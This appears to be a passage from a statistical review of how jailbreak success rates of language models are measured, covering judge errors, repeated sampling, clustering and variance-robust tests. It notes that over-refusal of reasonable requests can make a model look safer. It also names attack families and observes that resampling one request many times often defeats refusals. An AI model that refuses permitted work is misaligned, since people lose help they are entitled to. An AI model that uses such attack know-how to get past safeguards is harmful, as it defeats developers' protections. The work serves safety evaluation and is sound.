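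The choice of prompts can make a measurement invalid. In a large study of jailbreak attacks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without an attack, the judge's scores gave success rates of 31% to 52% across models, and up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were not forbidden under any reasonable reading of a policy, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten political requests, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model that answers reasonable requests like these scores worse than one that refuses them, so part of the difference between two models' scores may be a difference in helpfulness.

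MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a jailbreak benchmark that tests each model with plain harmful requests and with attacked versions of them, then reports the rise in the rate of unsafe responses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight models, or 7.57 percentage points. In version 0.5, the rise was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues advise against concluding that models have become much harder to jailbreak, because the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average rise of about 21 points, close to the old figure. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, which pulls the average down.

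### One attempt or many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherent estimands comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. A repeated-sampling attack had an ASR of 89%, and an attack that adds optimised text to the request had an ASR of 31%. For the sampling attack, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to select the most harmful-looking one, and sent it to the judge. For the optimised-text attack, they generated only one response. The 89% is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 31% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

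If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this is 0.98. A model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 would almost certainly count as jailbroken on that request.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat to separate the effect of the generation settings from that of repetition. They sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate per response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests went from practically no chance of success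 to a small one, which is enough to make at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

A rate per response therefore doesn't determine the rate over many attempts, and changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of requests and never with the others, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, A's ASR is ten times B's. From 12 attempts on, B's ASR is higher, and with 50 attempts it is 64% while A's is still 20%.

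Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single attempt without an attack, and 88% for the best of 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge.

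*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar experiment with 50 other requests. When Llama 2 7B answered each unmodified request once, none of three judges counted any response as a success. When it answered each request 100 times, a model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. The lead researcher, reading the responses informally, put the figure at about 42%. In another experiment, on Vicuna-7B, an attack based on repeated rewording beat one based on fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. After changes to both the number of attempts and the rewording attack's search method, the fictional scenarios won by 66% to 16%. Because both changed at once, it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the number of attempts.

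In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) set a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if a judge with some built-in randomness returns a harmful verdict every time it runs. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge tested, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. With the judge's randomness switched off, the number of verdicts made no difference, so the drop came from borderline responses whose labels flip from run to run. The precision of these figures is unclear because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another.

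The right number of attempts depends on the claim. A developer worried about persistent attackers has good reason to measure whether any of 100 attempts succeeds, while the rate per response suits a claim about ordinary use. Either way, every model must get the same number of attempts, as they did in the seven-model study.

### When the judge errs more on one model

A judge has two error rates that matter here. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it also labels harmful. If a fraction $\alpha$ of a model's responses are harmful, the judge correctly flags a fraction $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$ of all responses and wrongly flags $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$. The expected ASR is the sum:

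$$E(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Its mistakes are of different kinds, however. The published figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for system A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for system B. The expected ASRs are

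$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60.$$

System B appears 14 points easier to jailbreak although the two are equally robust. With 250 independent prompts for each system, the expected difference gives

$$z=\frac{0.60-0.46}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.60\times0.40}{250}+\dfrac{0.46\times0.54}{250}}}\approx 3.2.$$

That exceeds the Bonferroni threshold of 3.04 for 21 pairs. More prompts make the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the false difference stays at 14 points. With 1,000 prompts per system, $z$ would be about 6.3. A paired test would usually raise $z$ too, because it removes noise but not the bias.

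Some evidence suggests that judges err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error on other models. In the same study, a fixed rule gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. At least one of those rankings must be wrong, unless the two judges used different definitions of success.

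Error rates can also depend on the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating requests into less common languages was the most successful of eight attacks under keyword matching, at 96.0%, and the least successful under a model judge, at 2.7%. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In a review of 50 final responses from Vicuna-7B, 31 only translated the request back into English. A model that misunderstands many prompts would therefore look easy to jailbreak under keyword matching.

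Repeated attempts at a request raise the chance of a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses about 39.5% of the time. A judge that seems accurate on single responses may therefore be useless for counting requests with at least one success.

### Two judges for the same seven models

Niloy and Rahaman's main judge, Phi-4-14B, read the content of each response. They also used a rule that counted a response as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters. The table gives overall ASRs as percentages of prompts, with a separate column for responses that Phi-4-14B labelled fully harmful.

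| Model | Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | Content judge, harmful only | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

The omnibus test doesn't help in choosing between the judges. Chi-square is 174 with the content judge's main measure and 121 with the rule, and either would be very strong evidence that the models differ. But Llama-3.1-8B is the weakest model under the rule and the second most robust under the content judge. It scores 24 points above Llama-3-8B under the rule ($z \approx 6$), but the two are only 1.2 points apart under the content judge ($p = 0.73$).

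Niloy and Rahaman traced much of the discrepancy to apostrophes. The list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so the rule missed refusals with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 successes were such missed refusals, as were 31 of Llama-3.2-3B's 99. Removing only those lowers Llama-3.1-8B's success rate to 21.2%, which is no longer significantly different from Llama-3-8B's (p = 0.21). Mistral-7B becomes the weakest model, followed by Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, as under the content judge. Reading a few dozen responses before testing would have improved this comparison more than any choice of statistical test.

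The content judge may be wrong as well. Niloy and Rahaman haven't validated either judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than the content judge did. If nearly all of the responses are harmless, the main ASR is little more than a false positive rate, and the ranking may mostly reflect how often Phi-4-14B mislabels each model's harmless answers as harmful. Some studies have found that models favour their own output, though here Phi-4-14B gave itself a higher ASR than the rule did.

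Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful responses after seeing the content judge's results, and this choice also affects the ranking. Counting only fully harmful responses would move Phi-4-14B from fifth place to second, but its seven successes in 250 would be too few to rank it reliably against the models below it. These two columns differ because they apply different success criteria and so estimate different quantities, not because the judge made an error.

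### How far the objection goes

Valid measurement doesn't remove sampling error, and Chouldechova and colleagues call a hypothesis test the minimum for a claim that goes beyond the observed cases. Even if a perfect judge had confirmed every label for Gemma2-9B and Phi-4-14B, the unpaired p-value for their six-point difference would be 0.11. Chouldechova and colleagues' own repeated-sampling result of 83% comes from 160 requests, so its 95% interval runs from about 77% to 89%. That result couldn't establish a difference from 88% even if both teams had used the same judge.

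Judge error also does less damage when it is the same for every model. Subtracting one expected ASR from the other then gives

$$E(\mathrm{ASR}_A)-E(\mathrm{ASR}_B)=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

Any judge that flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones will shrink the difference without reversing it. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 turns a true difference of ten points into a measured difference of eight. If the models are equally robust, the expected difference is still zero, so the test doesn't produce extra false positives, but it needs more prompts to detect a real difference.

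For this reason, model rankings can stay the same even when the judge is poor. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the average ASR of Vicuna-7B over eight attacks was 87% under one judge, 47% under another and 28% under a third. Yet all three judges ranked Vicuna-7B as the easiest to jailbreak, Qwen3-8B second and Llama 2 7B last. The ranking reversals in that study were between attacks, whose responses differ more in kind than those of different models.

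Judge errors shared by all systems distort ratios of scores more than differences. MLCommons grades a system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference system, and Maple and colleagues expect this to remove part of the shared error. But compared with human labels, their judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. If these error rates applied to two systems with true unsafe rates of 5% and 10%, the expected scores would be 40.2% and 42.5%. The ratio of the scores would be only 1.06, although the ratio of the true rates is 2.

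The main check is whether the judge's errors differ between models, and how large a difference would explain the result. Llama-3.2-3B's ASR is 10.8 points above Phi-4-14B's under the content judge. If both had a true rate of 10% and the judge caught harmful responses equally well in both, a 12-point difference in false positive rates would produce the whole gap, because 90% of the responses are harmless and $0.9\times12=10.8$. Given how much apostrophes affected the rule-based scores, a difference of that size is quite possible. For Mistral-7B's lead of 31 points over the next model, the false positive rates would have to differ by about 35 points, which is harder to believe, though nobody has ruled it out.

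### Correcting the ASR with human labels

If researchers know the judge's error rates for a model, they can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For system B this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.5$, and for system A it gives $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.5$, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists use this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct for an imperfect diagnostic test.

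The error rates must come from responses like the ones under study. Inserting MLCommons' published error rates and its overall unsafe rate under attack gives

$$\frac{0.1865-0.379}{0.836-0.379}\approx-0.42,$$

which is impossible for a rate. Even if every response had been harmless, a judge with those error rates should have flagged about 38% of them, twice as many as it did. MLCommons had measured the error rates on 859 responses to attacks on 15 requests, from 12 systems. The benchmark itself used 264 requests and eight systems, and the judge evidently made fewer false positives there.

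It is safer to have people label a random sample of each model's own responses from the study. Let $q$ be the share of all $n$ responses that the judge calls harmful. In the sample of $m$ responses, let $h_1$ be the share that people find harmful among those the judge called harmful, and $h_0$ the share that they find harmful among those it called harmless. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\alpha=q\,h_1+(1-q)\,h_0,$$

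with a variance of approximately

$$\frac{q\,h_1(1-h_1)+(1-q)\,h_0(1-h_0)}{m}+\frac{q(1-q)(h_1-h_0)^2}{n}.$$

Suppose people label 100 of system B's 250 responses, and the sample matches the expected proportions. The judge labelled 60 of the 100 harmful, and people agree on 45. It labelled the other 40 harmless, but people find five of those harmful. The corrected rate is $0.60\times0.75+0.40\times0.125=0.50$, with a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval of 41% to 59%. The uncorrected interval, 54% to 66%, is narrower but excludes the true rate.

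The same correction for system A also gives 50%. This reduces the difference between the systems from 14 points, with an interval from 5 to 23, to zero, with an interval from −12 to 12. The wider interval is a better measure of the uncertainty in the difference because it includes the uncertainty about the judge.

The judge adds little precision in this example. The 100 human labels alone would give an interval of about 10 points either side, and adding the judge's 250 labels narrows that to just under 9. About 29 more human labels would give the same improvement. A more accurate judge would add more precision, but a researcher with a mediocre one may do better to pay for human labels and use fewer prompts.

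Human labels also contain errors. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of MLCommons' responses and reached an agreement of 0.88 on the final verdict, but a single reviewer labelled nearly all of the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone writes down what counts as harmful, because two careful people may otherwise apply different criteria.

Researchers also need to plan for the correction before running the study. Relabelling can't turn a success in 392 attempts into a rate per response unless they kept all 392 responses. Niloy and Rahaman didn't store full responses, and they gave their content judge only the first 500 characters of each. Labelling those records by hand now will still miss any response that opens with a warning and complies further down.

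## How related prompts and repeated responses distort the tests

A test can overstate or understate the evidence even when every label is accurate. The simplest formulas treat the labels as independent, but jailbreak labels are related in two ways. Labels from different models are related because the models answered the same prompts. Labels from the same model can also be related, for example when five prompts are variants of one base request or ten responses come from one prompt. Researchers often call both a failure of independence, but the two have opposite effects on a comparison of models.

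When models share prompts, an unpaired test overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Clustering, which is dependence among labels with a common source, can make a test understate that uncertainty. Suppose a researcher writes 50 base requests and turns each into five variants. If the wording made no difference to the model, the 250 labels would be 50 results, each appearing five times. A standard error calculated as if the 250 prompts were independent would then be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

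### When repeated prompts inflate false positives

*Safety Alignment Illusion*, the study of bias in six languages, rejects ANOVA because repeated prompts would inflate false positives. If each prompt had one score in each language, repeating prompts across languages would usually reduce false positives instead. But six open models scored every prompt in every language, so the total of 13,716 scores implies 2,286 scores per language from 381 prompts.

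Whether ANOVA would be too confident here depends on why the scores vary. Let $\sigma_P^2$ be the variance from prompts that score higher in every language, and $\sigma_{PL}^2$ the variance from prompts that score higher in one particular language, perhaps because the translation made a stereotype stronger. Let $\sigma_E^2$ be the remaining variance. With $n$ prompts and $m$ scores per prompt in each language, the difference between two languages' averages has a true variance of

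$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_{PL}^2+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}\right),\qquad\text{while ANOVA assumes}\qquad\frac{2}{nm}\left(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_{PL}^2+\sigma_E^2\right).$$

ANOVA's figure is too small when

$$(m-1)\,\sigma_{PL}^2>\sigma_P^2.$$

With one score per prompt, the left side is zero and ANOVA does not overstate significance. With six, it does if $\sigma_{PL}^2$ is more than a fifth of $\sigma_P^2$. Differences between the six models' average scores would raise that threshold, because ANOVA would count them as noise too. So the claim may be true of this study, but only because each language has several scores for the same prompt.

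The study instead uses a mixed model with a random effect for each prompt. This removes $\sigma_P^2$, which makes the test less conservative. But the paper describes no term for $\sigma_{PL}^2$, and without one the p-values tend to be too small whenever $\sigma_{PL}^2$ is above zero.

The same inequality applies to jailbreaks, with models in place of languages and variants of a base request in place of the six scores. One-way ANOVA gives p-values that are too large if hard requests are hard for every model, and too small if different models are weak on different requests.

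### The design effect

Take $n$ labels in equal clusters of $m$. Each label has variance $\sigma^2$, two labels from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and labels from different clusters are uncorrelated. The correlation $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which also equals the share of the variance that lies between clusters. The variance of the average label is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. Each label has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with the $m-1$ others in its cluster, so

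$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

The factor in brackets, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is the design effect. It is 1 when labels in a cluster are unrelated and $m$ when they are identical. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise estimate.

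With five variants per request and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the true standard error is about 1.5 times the one calculated by assuming independence. A test that ignores this correlation would give a false positive about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

The same formula applies to repeated responses to one prompt. In Miller's example, the chance of a positive label is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The labels have a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between prompts, so the ICC is 1/3. With ten responses per prompt, the design effect is 4. A researcher who pooled 2,500 labels from 250 prompts as if they were independent would report half the true standard error.

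The extra responses still add some information. In Miller's calculation, sampling two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. But sampling more responses can't cut it by more than two thirds, because it doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

### Clustering of the differences

In a paired comparison, the relevant ICC is that of the differences between the two models' labels, not of either model's labels alone. If a base request is equally easy for both models, each model's labels will match across its variants, but the differences between the models will still be close to zero. The clusters that affect the comparison are base requests where one model complies with many variants and the other refuses them all.

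Suppose each model's labels have a variance of 0.20. Of this, 0.06 comes from some base requests being easier for both models, 0.02 from some being easier for that model alone, and 0.12 from independent noise. The ICC of the labels is 0.08/0.20, or 0.40. The shared 0.06 cancels when one model's labels are subtracted from the other's, so the ICC of the differences is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.12), or 0.14. With five variants per base request, the design effect is 2.6 for one model's ASR but only 1.6 for the difference. The ICC of the differences can also be higher than that of the labels when a variant's wording has a large effect that is similar for both models, because that noise cancels too.

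The hypothetical McNemar comparison of Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B had 35 discordant prompts against 8 and a $z$ of 4.1. Suppose its 250 prompts were 50 base requests in five variants each, and the ICC of the differences was 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2 and the effective sample about 114 prompts, which gives

$$z=\frac{4.1}{\sqrt{2.2}}\approx 2.8.$$

This $z$ is again below the Bonferroni threshold of 3.04 for 21 pairs, and about the same as the $z$ from the unpaired test, which ignores both kinds of dependence. It would stay above the threshold only if the ICC were below about 0.21. Niloy and Rahaman do not report any such clusters, so both this adjustment and the overlap are hypothetical.

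### Correcting for clusters

The simplest remedy is to average within each base request. For each of the 50 requests, the researcher subtracts one model's success rate over the five variants from the other's, then runs an ordinary paired t test on the 50 differences. This requires no estimate of the ICC, because the variation among the 50 differences already reflects any clustering. But the averages don't show which variants succeeded.

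Cluster-robust standard errors keep the individual responses. Write $d_{ic}$ for the difference between the models on variant $i$ of request $c$, and $\bar d$ for the average difference. Miller's formula for paired, clustered data can be written as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The researcher subtracts the average difference from each variant's difference, adds up the results within each request, squares each total and sums the squares over requests. The researcher then takes the square root and divides by $n$. Adding before squaring lets deviations in the same direction build up.

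If Llama-3.2-3B complied with all five variants of a request and the other model complied with none, each deviation would be 1 − 0.108 = 0.892. The sum of the squared deviations would be 4.0, while the square of their sum would be 19.9. When a request's deviations have different signs, they partly cancel in the sum. When all clusters are the same size, the clustered standard error matches the one from averaging within requests, apart from a small correction for the number of clusters.

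A cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The researcher draws 50 base requests at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants of each drawn request with both models' labels. The researcher then calculates the difference in ASR for this new sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences form the confidence interval. The evalci library that Chandrahas describes includes a function for resampling whole clusters, which may be repeated responses or items that share a source text.

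Kaplan uses this method on sets of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and resamples the questions 10,000 times. When Kaplan compared two samples from the same model, the 95% intervals for one set excluded zero in two of 40 cases, as expected by chance. But this check can't show whether the correction for clustering works, because two samples from one model differ only by response noise. That noise is independent across paraphrases, so resampling individual paraphrases should also have passed the check.

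The fourth remedy is to add random effects to a regression. The logistic mixed model described earlier has an effect for each prompt. With variants, it also needs an effect for each base request and another for each combination of base request and model. The base-request effect covers difficulty that all the models share, but only the combination effect accounts for particular models being weak on particular requests. Leaving it out makes differences between models look more certain than they are. Repeated responses require a similar effect for each combination of prompt and model.

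### Few clusters and fixed attack families

All these methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the study, so the estimate is fairly good with 50 base requests but poor with five, however many responses each request has. Using a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters accounts for this uncertainty. With 50 clusters, the Bonferroni threshold for 21 pairs rises only from 3.04 to about 3.2. With five clusters, the threshold for even a single test at the 0.05 level rises from 1.96 to 2.78.

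A researcher who used 1.96 as the cutoff with five clusters would get a false positive about 12% of the time. The rate would rise to about 15% with the cluster-robust formula above, which underestimates the variance by a fifth with five clusters. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem either, since five clusters allow only 126 distinct resamples.

A large number of responses may come from a small number of clusters. Maple and colleagues tested their judge on 859 responses, but these came from attacks on only 15 base requests, or about 57 responses per request. If the judge's errors had an ICC of 0.05 within requests, the design effect would be 3.8 and the effective sample about 225. The MLCommons benchmark itself is less affected because it has 264 base requests.

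Those 264 requests consist of 24 from each of 11 hazard categories, such as hate and privacy. The categories are fixed strata rather than clusters, because MLCommons chose them in advance and would use the same 11 if it drew new requests. The five attack families in the seven-model study are also fixed strata if the claim is about those five families in equal proportions. Another draw of prompts would again include 50 from each family, so the differences between families are not sampling noise.

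Treating the attack families as clusters has a large effect on the result. The difference between Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B ranges from −4 to 50 points across the five families, with an average of 10.8 points. If the families were clusters, that average would have a standard error of 10 points, and p would be 0.34. This calculation would be right only if the claim were about attack families in general and these five were a random sample of them.

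Treating the families as strata instead lowers the standard error, because it no longer includes the differences between families. With the hypothetical 35 and 8 discordant prompts and no clustering, it would fall from 2.5 to 2.2 points.

A study can have both strata and clusters. If each base request appears once in every attack family, averaging the scores within each request accounts for both, because every average contains the same mix of families.

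### How much dependence researchers have found

Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. In DROP and RACE-H, several reading questions refer to one passage, and MGSM consists of mathematics questions translated into several languages. The last column is the ICC that would produce each ratio if all clusters were the same size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Implied ICC |
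|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10.0 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

MGSM most resembles a jailbreak study, because its translations of a question are like rewordings of a base request. Its implied ICC of 0.28 is close to the 0.3 assumed for the hypothetical pair. But Miller's ratios are for the scores of single models, and the ICC of the differences between two models could be higher or lower.

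*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse requests for help with biological research. Its 141 prompts are related in groups of three, with each of the 47 groups presenting the same task at three levels of risk. The study also has repeated responses, since every model answered each prompt five times.

For some models, those five responses seem to have had nearly identical outcomes. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts changed from mostly complied with to mostly refused, and none changed the other way. Weidener and colleagues ran McNemar's test on individual responses rather than prompts, and the discordant counts were 112 and 1, or about five responses for each changed prompt.

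Counting responses gives a $z$ of 10.4, while counting prompts gives 4.8. Both are very strong evidence of a change, but treating repeated responses as independent could make a weak result look strong. It can also make confidence intervals too narrow. Opus 4.7 refused in 180 of 235 responses to the lowest-risk prompts, or 76.6%, and the published interval of 70.8% to 81.6% treats all 235 as independent. If the five responses to each prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be 47, and the interval would run from about 63% to 86%.

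Weidener and colleagues report a variance between prompts of 0.405 in log-odds, and an ICC of about 0.022. The usual formula for a logistic model adds a fixed response variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29, and gives a much higher figure:

$$\frac{0.405}{0.405+3.29}\approx 0.11.$$

They don't state how they calculated theirs. They may have used the scale of the yes/no labels, where the large differences between models add to the total variance. A rough conversion to that scale, using the published refusal rates, gives 0.015 to 0.03, which is consistent with 0.022 but doesn't confirm the method.

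Even an ICC of 0.022 isn't negligible when clusters are large. The main regression covers 18 models, so each prompt has about 90 responses, and the design effect for the average refusal rate over all models would be about 3. Much of that dependence cancels out in comparisons between models, because every model answered the same prompts.

The choice of cluster matters most for Weidener and colleagues' main finding, that the odds of refusing are 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models. The 95% interval for this odds ratio is 14.6 to 30.3 when standard errors are clustered by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 when they are clustered by model. The standard error in log-odds is about 3.6 times as large with clustering by model. The researchers rightly prefer the wider interval, because the comparison is between companies and each model belongs to only one. Even that interval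 may be too narrow, because the study has 18 models and only four are from Anthropic.

Standard errors can also be too small for reasons other than related prompts or repeated responses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in studies of safety and political ideology, which makes the corrected errors about two to three times as large. Kaplan cites the range as 40% to 60%.

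Most of the missing uncertainty in Messing's safety study came from the choice of judge. Three judge models rated 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreement about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. If a study uses only one judge, that judge's leniency affects every score, as if the whole study were a single cluster, so adding prompts doesn't reduce the resulting error.

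Messing shows the consequence with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. Messing had judge models score the same pairs and treated the average over three judges and five sets of instructions as the correct value. With one judge and one set of instructions, a nominal 95% interval contained that value only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs, although coverage was reasonable with 100.

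These corrections apply to the score of a single system and don't carry over directly to a comparison of models, because errors that a judge makes equally on every model largely cancel in a comparison. Errors that depend on the model remain, and Messing acknowledges that the analysis doesn't capture them.

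## Unequal sample sizes, unequal variances and missing cells

Niloy and Rahaman collected 250 responses from each of seven models, with no missing cells. Many studies have more responses from some models than from others. Commercial providers charge for each response and limit how fast a user can send requests, so researchers may test their models on fewer prompts. Some attacks need access to a model's internal parameters, which most commercial developers don't provide. Requests also time out, and providers' filters block some responses before the researcher sees them.

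ANOVA remains valid with unequal sample sizes if its other assumptions hold. With 50 responses from one model and 450 from another, the F test still gives 5% false positives, but the comparison is only as precise as one with 90 responses from each model. ANOVA becomes misleading when the models' scores also differ in variance, or when the models answered a different mix of prompts.

### Unequal variances in graded scores

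Suppose a judge grades responses from 0 to 5, and two models have $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent responses with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The difference between their average grades has a variance of $\sigma_1^2/n_1+\sigma_2^2/n_2$. ANOVA instead pools the two variances, weighting each by its sample size. In large samples, this gives

$$\frac{n_1\sigma_1^2+n_2\sigma_2^2}{n_1+n_2}\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_2}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_1}.$$

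When comparing two models, ANOVA in effect divides each model's variance by the other model's sample size. This makes no difference when the samples are the same size. Suppose, however, that one model has 50 responses with a variance of 4 and the other has 200 with a variance of 1. The true variance of the difference is 0.085, but ANOVA uses 0.040, so a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive about 18% of the time. If the larger sample has the larger variance instead, the true variance is 0.040 and ANOVA uses 0.085. The false positive rate then falls to about 0.4%, and the test misses many real differences.

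*Guidance for data analysis in split-plot designs when parametric assumptions are violated* reports the same pattern in simulations with more groups, using designs that compare groups and also measure each group repeatedly. When the largest group had the smallest variance and the variances differed by a factor of five, the F test for differences between groups had a false positive rate of up to 19.7%. When the variances differed by a factor of two, the test was reliable only if the group sizes were nearly equal. A bootstrap version did better, but its false positive rate reached 13.8%.

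Welch's ANOVA avoids the problem by using a separate variance for each model. Let $s_j^2$ be the variance of model $j$'s grades. Its weight is $w_j=n_j/s_j^2$, so precisely measured averages count for more. With $W=\sum_j w_j$ and the weighted average $\tilde y=\sum_j w_j\bar y_j/W$, the test is

$$F_W=\frac{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j w_j(\bar y_j-\tilde y)^2}{1+\frac{2(k-2)}{k^2-1}\Lambda},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_j\frac{(1-w_j/W)^2}{n_j-1},$$

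with $k-1$ and $(k^2-1)/(3\Lambda)$ degrees of freedom.

In a hypothetical comparison of three models, model A has 50 responses with an average grade of 2.0 and a variance of 4. Models B and C have 200 responses each, averages of 1.5 and 1.4, and variances of 1. The ordinary F is 5.4, with p = 0.005. Welch's F is 2.3 on 2 and 122 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.10. The ordinary test exaggerates the evidence because most of the pooled variance comes from the two models whose grades vary less.

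The matching pairwise test is Games-Howell, which counts two models as different if

$$|\bar y_i-\bar y_j|>q\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac{s_i^2}{n_i}+\frac{s_j^2}{n_j}\right)}.$$

The critical value $q$ comes from the same distribution as in Tukey's test, but its degrees of freedom depend on the pair:

$$\nu=\frac{\left(s_i^2/n_i+s_j^2/n_j\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_i^2/n_i)^2}{n_i-1}+\dfrac{(s_j^2/n_j)^2}{n_j-1}}.$$

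Under Games-Howell, model A in the example must differ from another model by about 0.70 grades for the difference to be significant. Tukey-Kramer, a version of Tukey's test for unequal samples that keeps the pooled variance, requires only 0.43. Model A's differences of 0.5 and 0.6 would therefore be significant under Tukey-Kramer but not under Games-Howell. Simulations in *A Robust Procedure for Comparing Multiple Means under Heteroscedasticity in Unbalanced Designs* showed that Tukey-Kramer was too conservative when the larger groups had larger variances and gave far too many false positives when the smaller groups did.

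Games-Howell can have low power in small samples. *A Practical Guide to Choosing Multiple-Comparison Tests for Efficacy Analysis* applied 15 pairwise tests to data from small animal studies of cancer treatments. Tukey's test detected 62.2% of differences of 1.2 to 2 standard deviations, while Games-Howell detected 24.9%. Most of this disadvantage should disappear with hundreds of responses per model, because each model's variance is then well estimated. Delacre (2020) argues for Welch's test over the classical F test in psychology, where the assumptions of normal data and equal variances are often unrealistic. The same advice applies to graded jailbreak scores, since a model that refuses nearly everything has a much smaller variance than one that sometimes complies.

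Neither Welch's ANOVA nor Games-Howell accounts for shared prompts. When the models answered the same prompts, paired t tests with Holm's correction handle both the shared prompts and the unequal variances, because each pair of models has its own standard error. Mandujano Reyes also recommends Holm or Bonferroni for unbalanced designs, where Tukey's guarantee is no longer exact.

### Yes/no labels and borrowed error terms

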